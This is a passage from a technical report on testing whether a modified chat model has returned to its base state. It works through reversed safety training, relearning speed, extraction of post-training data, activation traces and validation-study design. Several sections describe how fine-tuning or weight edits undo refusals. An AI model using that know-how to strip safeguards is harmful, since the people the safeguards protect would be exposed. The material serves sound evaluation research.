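| 512 steps | −1.064 | −1.085 | −1.067 |
| 1,024 steps | −1.041 | −1.051 | −1.039 |

In run 1, the models with 128 and 1,024 steps of safety training differ by 1.152 − 1.041 = 0.111 nats per token. Over a 100-token answer, this adds up to 11.1 nats, so the model with more safety training gives a typical safe answer a probability about 66,000 times as high. The gaps in the other two runs are 0.100 and 0.102 nats per token.

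Yet the two models give safe answers about equally often. This is possible because a safe answer can be worded in so many ways that each wording has a tiny probability. Training can make the answers it used much more likely and other safe answers less likely, without changing the total probability of a safe answer.

The gap between the base model and the model with 128 steps is twice as large, at 0.224 nats, but it is weaker evidence. The protocol describes the base model only as "base model (depth 0)" and mentions no reverse training for it. The other models were all trained on unsafe answers from the same collection, which could have taught them the vocabulary and format of BeaverTails answers in general. If the base model also lacked the warm-up on instructions, that would widen the gap further.

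The film review results suggest that some of the gap between the base and reversed models may come from the reverse stage itself. When the forward stage used positive reviews, the values in run 1 were −3.000 for the base model, −2.893 for the model reversed after 128 forward steps and −2.874 for the one reversed after 1,024. About 85% of the total difference was therefore present after the shortest forward stage. All the reversed models had also trained on negative reviews, which would help a model predict positive ones even if it had never trained on any. Putting a base model through only the reverse stage would show how much of the gap comes from that stage.

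The comparison between 128 and 1,024 steps avoids most of this problem because both models went through both stages, though they may have needed different amounts of reverse training to reach the same score. The researchers also measured log-probability on the same answers they used for training. Going by the reported batch size, 128 steps would cover about a quarter of those answers, while 1,024 steps would cover all of them twice. Part of the trace may therefore be memorization of particular answers, which would still be a departure from the base model's distribution but would be weaker evidence about the model's safety. Measuring the log-probability of safe answers not used in training would separate this memorization from a more general shift toward safe answers.

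The results for harmful advice are noisier. In run 1, the log-probability was −2.080 after 128 steps of forward training, −1.925 after 512 and −2.131 after 1,024, so the model trained longest had a smaller trace than the one trained least. In the other two runs, the longest training left the largest trace, but in all three the log-probability was lower after 256 steps than after 128. The behavior score used only 44 prompts, so one answer changed it by 2.3 percentage points, and the researchers counted scores within 3 points as a match. All the reversed models still predicted the forward data better than the base model did.

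Huang and colleagues consider the results compatible with elasticity, the proposed tendency of models to return toward their pretrained state. But they point out that elasticity alone does not explain why models with the same score still differ depending on their earlier training.

### Relearning speed

A second trace appeared in the third stage, when the models trained on the safe answers again. Those with more safety training in the first stage became safe again faster. The same happened with film reviews and with harmful advice, where a few steps of further training on bad advice brought the bad behavior back. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect.

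In their explanation, reverse training can return the rate of safe answers to its starting level without restoring the original mix of safe answers. If the few safe answers the model still gives resemble those it was trained on, training it on the same answers again has a larger effect.

The simplest version of their theory covers a model that outputs a single token. Let S be the probability that the token is safe, a the model's distribution over tokens when its output is safe, b the distribution when its output is unsafe, and p the distribution of the training data. A small training step of size η changes S by about

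ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [(a − b)·p − S·Σa² + (1 − S)·Σb²]

The term (a − b)·p, called the "driving force", is large when the training data resembles the model's safe outputs more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms in the brackets make up the "rebound force", which depends only on the model's current distribution.

Suppose there are two safe tokens and two unsafe ones, and the training data always contains the first safe token. Two models give safe outputs 20% of the time and split their unsafe outputs evenly. The first model has had no safety training and also splits its safe outputs evenly, so its bracketed term is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80. The second had safety training that was later reversed, and 90% of its safe outputs are still the first safe token, so its bracketed term is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 1.14. The second model therefore relearns about 42% faster at first,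 although a test of safety rates would find no difference between the two.

The rebound force also implies that safety training on narrow data is easier to undo. When S is close to 1, this force is about −Σa². If each refusal sentence counts as one token, Σa² is 1 for a model that always refuses with the same sentence and 0.1 for a model that uses ten sentences equally often. Huang and colleagues tested this idea with four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behavior faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A rapid loss of refusals may therefore reflect repetitive safety data rather than a return to the base model.

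The full theory covers whole answers, but it assumes that the way training on one text affects predictions on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. The theory applies to supervised fine-tuning with limited data. The experiments used 8,192 examples per stage and models with at most about 8 billion parameters, while companies often use far more data and add reinforcement learning. The researchers also could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size. They describe their results as consistent with the theory, so other explanations of faster relearning remain possible.

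A tester could still use relearning speed without accepting the theory, by giving the base model and the modified model the same safety training and comparing how quickly their refusal rates rise. The two models should start from similar refusal rates. Otherwise, a difference in starting point can look like a difference in learning speed, because the factor S(1 − S) is 0.16 when S is 20% and 0.25 when S is 50%. A modified model that retains some ability to act as an assistant might learn any question-answering task faster. Training both models on an unrelated task with a new answer format would show how much of the advantage is specific to safety.

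Research on unlearning supports the general idea. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that models can appear to have forgotten information even though a small amount of fine-tuning restores the original behavior. It proposes comparing the models' internal representations as well as their task scores.

### Extracting post-training data

Post-training can also leave traces in the form of examples that a model still reproduces. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered such examples from two chat models whose post-training data is public. They use "alignment data" broadly, to include mathematics and reasoning problems as well as safety examples. Chat-template markers usually first appear in post-training, so the researchers prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model generated both a question and an answer.

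The researchers then looked for the closest match to each output among the 939,000 examples used in the model's supervised fine-tuning. They used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as a match, a threshold they chose by reading examples. One generated algebra problem had a similarity of 0.986 to a training example but only 0.699 on a measure that compares characters, mainly because its multiple-choice options contained different numbers. At the usual threshold of 0.90, character comparison found almost no memorized examples, and Barbero and colleagues estimate that it missed at least nine in ten.

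Embeddings detect paraphrases, but a close match is weaker evidence of memorization than a long verbatim passage. In one generated problem, a girl named Emily was 54 inches tall and grew more than her brother. In the matched training example, which had a similarity of 0.95, Emily was 55 inches tall and grew more than her sister. A model that had learned this kind of problem from other sources might write something equally close. Unrelated outputs also score fairly high. The average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892 when the researchers gave the model the opening of the template, and 0.857 when they gave it only a general start marker.

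The outputs still contained much of what post-training had taught. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 filtered outputs and compared it with the version trained on the original data. The model trained on the outputs scored higher on school math problems (78% against 74%) but lower on a test of following instructions (50% against 66%).

Reinforcement learning also left traces. This is more surprising, because it rewards a model's answers and does not directly train it to write the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from the Qwen2.5 7B base model, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Barbero and colleagues also compared the probability of each training question before and after this training. Many became more likely, with some rising from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

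To use these methods on a modified model, a tester would generate the same number of outputs from the base, chat and modified models and count how many match the post-training data. As a negative control, the tester would also count matches with an equally large collection of similar examples that none of the models had trained on. If the modified model matched the post-training data more often than its base did, and the control collection showed no such difference, the modified model would have kept a trace of post-training.

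The choice of base also matters here. Barbero and colleagues found that models are more likely to memorize a post-training example if similar ones appeared earlier in training, so some matches may come from pretraining. A base model may write nonsense after unfamiliar chat markers, but comparing the probabilities of post-training examples as plain text avoids this problem. This is the membership test used for pretraining data, applied to post-training examples.

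OpenAI has not published the post-training data for gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot search it for matches. They could only check whether gpt-oss-20b-base still writes plausible user questions and answers when given the opening of the chat template. It probably does, because VentureBeat reported that it still reasons within the template, and the web pages used to fine-tune it would rarely have contained the template's markers.

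### Traces in internal activations

Some researchers look for traces of post-training in activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text. Activations can reveal a change that does not appear in a short sample of outputs. But reordering a model's interchangeable units changes its activations without changing its output. A difference in activations is therefore evidence against the claim that a model has the same output distribution as the base only if it also affects the output.

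Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a tool called a crosscoder. It breaks the activations of both models into a shared list of features, each of which has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. If d is the length of a feature's direction, the score

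½ · (1 + (d_chat − d_base) / max(d_chat, d_base))

is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0.5 for one equally strong in both, and 0 for one found only in the base model. With lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, for example, the score is 0.975.

With an earlier way of training crosscoders, many features that seemed unique to the chat model were also present in the base model. With an improved version, the researchers found features that respond to harmful instructions, stereotypes and false statements by the user. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers.

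To test whether the features also affect the output, they added selected chat features to the base model's activations in a middle layer and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. Using the chat model's activations only at the template markers worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half. A tester could look for the same features in a modified model, starting at the template markers.

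Minder and colleagues caution that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. They also mainly studied one layer of small models, and much of the difference between the base and chat versions lay outside the features they found.

Other methods can miss chat training almost completely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by some of the same researchers, examined 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking. The researchers averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and translated it into words. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many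 questions. But when the researchers applied the method to broad chat training, they found "minimal or no detectable traces".

Mixing ordinary web text into the narrow fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. One web text for every ten fine-tuning examples made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The web text was added during the fine-tuning, so the result does not show that later training on web pages erases a trace. But a tester who found nothing with this method in a modified chat model would learn very little, because the method might also have found nothing before the model was modified.

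A classifier trained to detect traces of post-training may be more sensitive. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers could detect with over 90% accuracy whether a model had gone through unlearning, even from responses to prompts unrelated to the removed information. The traces were clearest in activations just before the final output probabilities. But in the model Yi-34B, one unlearning method left a trace that was visible in an earlier layer and not in the last one, so checking a single layer can give a false negative. Classifiers may not be as accurate at detecting reversed safety training, but researchers could test this by training and evaluating one on base models and on models whose safety training is known to have been reversed.

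Fine-tuning also disturbs activations in ways unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues repeated their harmfulness test with a classifier that distinguished long requests from short ones. At the last token of the chat template, the length classifier kept a median of 72% of its original separation in models that still refused and 58% in models with weakened refusals. The corresponding figures for harmfulness were 87% and 38%. Some of the loss is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, so testers need a control like this before treating a weaker harmfulness signal as evidence that safety post-training is disappearing.

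### When a test finds no trace

How much a negative result means depends on how often the test detects traces that are really there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that a modified model has kept some of its post-training. The test wrongly reports a trace in 5% of true base models and misses 40% of the traces that exist. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model has kept a trace is

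(0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.79

If the test missed only 5% of traces, the probability would fall to about 0.32. The tester can estimate the miss rate by running the test on positive controls, models known to contain a trace. The original chat model is the easiest to obtain, but its trace may be much stronger than the one left after a reversal. Reversed models like those of Huang and colleagues are harder and more realistic cases.

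A negative result also applies only to the inputs tested. The behavior of gpt-oss-20b-base suggests that a model might show no trace of post-training on news articles but a strong one after the chat markers. If the developer included assistant dialogues in pretraining, the base model will share many features with the chat model, and if a modified model lacked those features, that would be evidence that it had not returned to the base state.

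A model with no trace of post-training may still differ greatly from its base model. Long training on unrelated text could erase what the model learned in post-training along with much of what it learned in pretraining. The tester could then extract neither the developer's example answers nor the books that the base model could recite.

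## How the tests compare and how a claim could be checked

Running all of these tests on one modified model would probably give mixed results, because the tests address different claims and fail in different ways. In the table, a false positive wrongly suggests that the model has returned to its base state, and a false negative wrongly suggests that it has not.

| Test | Claim it bears on | What it needs | Main false positive | Main false negative |
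|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Memorization | Base model; passages probably in the training data | Fine-tuning on unrelated books also brings recitation back | One improbable token stops a recitation |
| Membership inference | Memorization | Base model; known training data | The fine-tuning data contains some of the test texts | Fine-tuning on similar text shrinks the gap between members and non-members |
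| Held-out loss | Distribution | Base model | Equal loss with different predictions | Fine-tuning on text like the test text pushes the loss below the base model's |
| KL divergence | Distribution | Base model | An average over web text hides differences in chats | Rounding of the weights adds distance |
| Continuation and chat-template tests | Distribution | Base model | Training on web pages teaches a chat model to continue text | The base model already imitated assistants |
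| Residual traces | Distribution | Base model; often the post-training data | The method misses a trace that exists | The trace comes from pretraining or from the latest fine-tuning |
| Distance between weights | Weights | Base model | The chat model was already very close to its base | The public base model is not the checkpoint that post-training started from |
| Refusal rate | Refusals | Base model, to show a return to its level | Harmless fine-tuning also lowers refusals | The base model refuses too, so a faithful copy seems unrestored |

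Only the bare claim that a model no longer refuses can do without the base model.

A tester who compares a modified model with its base could find mostly the effects of the modification and mistake them for traces of post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes an experiment in which researchers compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their original base models, so the difference also included all of post-training. An AI agent still identified the subject of the narrow fine-tuning about as well as it did when the difference left out post-training.

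### When the tests disagree

Liu and colleagues restored much of the recitation in the chat version of Llama-3.1-405B by training it to write fiction. That training does not make it a base model, so the result supports the memorization claim but leaves the distribution claim open. A clear difference in output is more informative, because once the tester has ruled out the false negatives in the table, one such difference is enough to reject the distribution claim, however many other tests the model passes.

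Models can also behave alike on tests and still differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues found models whose safety scores had returned to their starting level but whose log-probabilities on the earlier training data had not. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a difference that appeared only after more training. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 1B model and gave each copy different text for its last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical training on example replies, the six scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability, so a tester who compared only these scores would have called them equivalent. The researchers then trained all six on the same pairs of better and worse replies. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had ended its pretraining on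 general web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had ended on safety text.

The mismatch between weights and behavior can be even larger. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusals and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, about 0.1% of which had refusals as answers. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6% after the edit and rose to 61% after the fine-tuning. In SOLAR-10.7B it went from 60% to 4% and back to 62%, so judged by refusals alone, this model looked fully restored. Yet across all the experiments, fine-tuning reversed an average of only 0.4% of the edit, so the models had started refusing again through some other mechanism. This experiment restored safety behavior instead of removing it, but in both cases a return to the old refusal rate is equally poor evidence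 that the old weights have returned.

Finally, a model can be close to its base on average and still respond very differently in chats, because an average over web text gives chats almost no weight. The choice of text mattered a great deal when Bach and colleagues repaired a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B chat model in steps. By the third step, the correlation between its losses and the original chat model's was 0.996 on harmful text but only 0.460 on general instructions. When results differ this much between kinds of text, the claim should be narrowed to the kind tested, for example "it matches its base model on web pages" instead of "it matches its base model".

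### What a single result is worth

Testers can use Bayes' rule to weigh these results. In a hypothetical example, a modified model has either returned to its base state or been fine-tuned for another purpose, such as writing fiction. A tester considers the second explanation four times as likely, so the odds of restoration are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

Suppose that memorized passages appear in 90% of restored base models and in 80% of models fine-tuned for another purpose. A hit then multiplies the odds by

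0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125

The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.28, and the probability of restoration rises from 20% to 22%.

Now suppose the tester measures the distance from the base model on chat-formatted text, and that 70% of restored models but only 5% of the others come within the tolerance. A pass multiplies the odds by 14 and raises the probability from 20% to 78%. This test misses three times as many restored models as the memorization test, but it is far more useful because restored models pass it much more often than the others do.

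Repeating a weak test adds less evidence when the results are correlated. If hits on ten passages each independently multiplied the odds by 1.125, together they would multiply the odds by about 3.2 and raise the probability to 45%. But the hits probably have a common cause, the model's return to continuing documents. A model that recites one passage will then tend to recite the others under either explanation. If all ten passages always succeeded or failed together, ten hits would provide no more evidence than one.

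The same applies to different tests of related properties. For results X and Y, the correct factor is

[P(X | restored) / P(X | other)] × [P(Y | X, restored) / P(Y | X, other)]

where the second ratio asks how likely Y is once X has happened. Let X be a hit in an extraction test and Y a larger gap in a membership test, each worth 1.125 alone. If Y follows X in 98% of restored models and 97% of the others, the second ratio is only 1.01. The two results together are worth about 1.14, while multiplying the separate factors would give 1.27.

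Two results can also be stronger evidence together than separately if the rival explanation seldom produces both. Long training on web pages may move a model's weights away from the base model's, so if a model's predictions and weights had both moved closer to the base model's, it would be harder to explain as an ordinary fine-tune.

Nobody knows what percentage of restored models, or of other models, would recite the passages. To estimate this, researchers would have to build many models of both kinds and count how many do. If 9 of 10 restored models and 8 of 10 others recited the passages, the exact 95% intervals would run from 55% to nearly 100% and from 44% to 97%. Those results could not show whether reciting the passages is evidence of restoration at all.

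### A validation study

A study that could supply such numbers needs a model family whose base model, chat model and training data are public. It would compare five models:

- the base model
- the chat model
- the modified model, which is the chat model after the fine-tuning under test
- an unrelated fine-tune, which is the chat model after the same amount of training on text that gives no reason to expect a return to the base state, such as ordinary instructions with answers
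- a fine-tuned base model, which is the base model after the same fine-tuning as the modified model

The unrelated fine-tune is a control for false positives. If it scores as well as the modified model on a test, that test does not detect restoration. The fine-tuned base model shows what a complete reversal would look like. Fine-tuning changes any model, so even a fully successful modification would leave some distance from the original base model. If the modification had erased every effect of post-training, the modified model and the fine-tuned base model should be about as close as two training runs with different random seeds.

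The table shows invented results. The last two columns give the recovered share, (M − C) / (B − C), for the modified model and for the unrelated fine-tune.

| Test | Base | Chat | Modified | Unrelated fine-tune | Fine-tuned base | Share, modified | Share, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages extracted, of 100 | 40 | 10 | 34 | 31 | 42 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 90% | 25% | 30% | 18% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
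| KL from base, web text (nats) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| KL from base, chat-formatted text (nats) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The unrelated fine-tune did nearly as well as the modified model on extraction and refusals, so the modified model's shares are weak evidence of restoration, even though on their own they suggest the reversal mostly worked. On web text, the modified model is almost as close to the base as the fine-tuned base model is, which is good evidence of a return to the base on that kind of text. On chat-formatted text it is eight times as far away, so much of the post-training remains.

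#### Choices to make in advance

The researchers should publish their passages, prompts, scores and thresholds before they test anything, because later choices can change the results considerably. Banaei and colleagues, for example, identified 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate with one threshold for all sources, and 16.5% with a separate threshold for each source. They had specified their main score in advance but added the separate thresholds later, and they label that analysis exploratory.

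Prompts matter just as much, because a search tailored to each passage can make a model produce text it has not memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried an existing method that searches for a prompt to draw out a chosen sentence. With slightly relaxed rules for success, it worked on Llama 2 13B for both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

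Each of the five models needs its own memorization threshold, since fine-tuning on web pages can make a model assign higher probability to all prose. The tester uses unseen passages to set each threshold at the same false-positive rate, then subtracts that rate from the share of training passages above the threshold. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues call the result the calibrated memorization rate. For Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B, it was 2.64% at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The calibrated rate can replace the raw count when calculating the recovered share. Their false-positive guarantee applies to each passage separately, so testing 1,000 unmemorized passages at a rate of 1% would produce about ten false positives.

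#### Unseen and planted passages

Cooper describes two kinds of negative control. The first tests the same model on different text, such as books published after its training. The second, which Cooper considers weaker, tests the same text on a model that never trained on it. Li and colleagues used the second kind in their test of email addresses. Planted passages allow both, because researchers choose at random which passages go into the training data and can train an otherwise identical model without them.

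The number of copies of each planted document should vary, because single copies would suit tests that pool many documents and repeated copies would suit extraction. In an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model from Wei and colleagues, Wikipedia passages planted four times had a detectably lower loss than unseen ones, but exact recitation differed detectably only at 16 copies. Banaei and colleagues planted scientific papers up to 32 times and could identify most of them individually once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times.

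The timing of the planted text also matters, because Hubble models that trained on it only in the first quarter of pretraining no longer showed memorization of it at the end. A study that planted its passages that early might find no memorization for post-training to hide or for fine-tuning to recover. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for adding experimental text to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints by continuing their pretraining. Researchers who use it would then have to repeat the post-training, which takes little compute only for small models.

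#### Intervals and sample size

Every recovered share should be reported with an interval. A simple way to calculate one is to draw a new set of passages at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the share. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. If the difference between the base and chat models is not clearly distinguishable from zero, the researchers should report the scores without the share.

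An extraction test needs many passages because models recite few of them. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), an OLMo 3 model correctly continued 1.8% of about 1,000 training passages for 50 tokens in at least one of ten attempts (95% interval 1.0% to 2.7%). For example, a base model might recite 18 of 1,000 passages, the chat model 6 of those 18, and the modified model 6 of the 12 that the chat model lost. The recovered share would then be 0.5, with an exact 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.79. With ten times as many passages and the same proportions, the interval would be 0.41 to 0.59. Comparing the probabilities that the models assign to all the passages would use the data better, because it includes passages that no model recites.

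The interval should also cover variation between training runs, which reached 26 percentage points of compliance in one case studied by Cao and colleagues. The researchers therefore need several runs of each kind of fine-tuning, because one modified model cannot represent a method.

### Open model families in late 2026

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the strongest candidate among larger models. The European Open Source AI Index lists its pretraining data, post-training data, base weights, chat weights and training code as public. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints from between post-training stages, so researchers can measure each stage separately.

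This matters for refusals because more post-training does not always increase them. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the research company Goodfire had used these materials to study Olmo's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This training improved the model's general abilities but also made it comply with more harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred reply encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Researchers who used only the finished chat model would miss this and could mistake an effect of ordinary post-training for a partial reversal.

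A first study would take fewer resources with OLMo 2 1B. Once Banaei and colleagues release the base and chat versions of their model and its twin, researchers could complete the set of five for each by adding a modified model, an unrelated fine-tune and a fine-tuned base model. The Hubble suite has more planted text and larger models, but they are only pretrained, so researchers would have to do the post-training themselves.

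Testing a second model family would show whether the results hold elsewhere. Apertus is a good choice because its Swiss developers publish its training data and code. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing center where they trained it, announced version 1.5 on July 24. The newsletter Interconnects describes Marin 32B, a base model, as truly open, and the European Open Source AI Index includes SmolLM3 and YuLan-Mini. The index also includes gpt-oss, so a listing doesn't establish that a model is fully open. Researchers have to check that each item they need is available for the exact version they use.

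No published study appears to have compared all five models. Liu and colleagues tested a base, a chat and a fine-tuned chat model, but from a family whose training data is not public. Banaei and colleagues had the training data and the controls but did not try to return the chat model to its base state. Huang and colleagues reversed safety training and knew the true base models, but they measured behavior and likelihood on the safety data, not memorization of pretraining text. A study comparing all five could mostly combine existing methods.

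### Claims without a public base model

For gpt-oss, outsiders can still report changes from the original chat model, such as more extraction of memorized text, fewer refusals or a new tendency to continue plain text. Comparing these results with an unrelated fine-tune of gpt-oss would show whether the changes are specific to training on web pages, and doesn't require the base model. However, neither comparison can show that the base model has been restored.

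Some distances can refute a restoration even so. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, in that going from one model to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If d is this distance, averaged over the same positions in the same text, then

d(base, modified) ≥ d(base, chat) − d(chat, modified)

A tester can measure the last term without the base model. As an invented example, suppose that on chat-formatted text the chat model in every open family is at least 0.5 from its base, and the modified gpt-oss is only 0.2 from the original gpt-oss. If gpt-oss resembles those families, the modified model must still be at least 0.3 from its base. In general, a model that has barely moved away from the chat model cannot have returned to a distant base. A large move would not show that the model had returned to its base, because it could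 have gone in any direction.

OpenAI could settle the matter by running a published set of tests on its own copy of the base model and reporting the scores. It would not have to release the weights, but outsiders would have to trust its measurements.

### From one model family to another

A test's failure modes are more likely to carry over between model families than its thresholds and error rates, which need to be measured again in each family. If an unrelated fine-tune of Olmo 3 passes an extraction test, testers have reason to distrust that test for gpt-oss too. But a test that works perfectly on Olmo 3 may still fail on gpt-oss, which had different post-training and stores most of its weights at about four bits each.

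Results can also depend on the kind of fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning the edited models on instructions raised their average refusal rate to 61%, while training the same models with reinforcement learning on a different dataset left it at 7%. A test validated on models fine-tuned on web pages may therefore be unreliable for models trained with reinforcement learning.

Scale is another limit. Lu and colleagues found the same hidden difference in a second small model, Pythia-1B, but it nearly vanished when the last window of text was only a few hundredths of a percent as large as the earlier pretraining data. An effect that spoils a test in a small, briefly trained model may not matter in a large one, and the reverse is also possible.

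The best check is to fix a test and its thresholds in one model family and apply them unchanged to others. Even if the test worked in three randomly chosen families, the upper 95% confidence limit for its failure rate across families would be 63%. Developers who release base models are also not a random sample, since those who keep them private may train their models differently.
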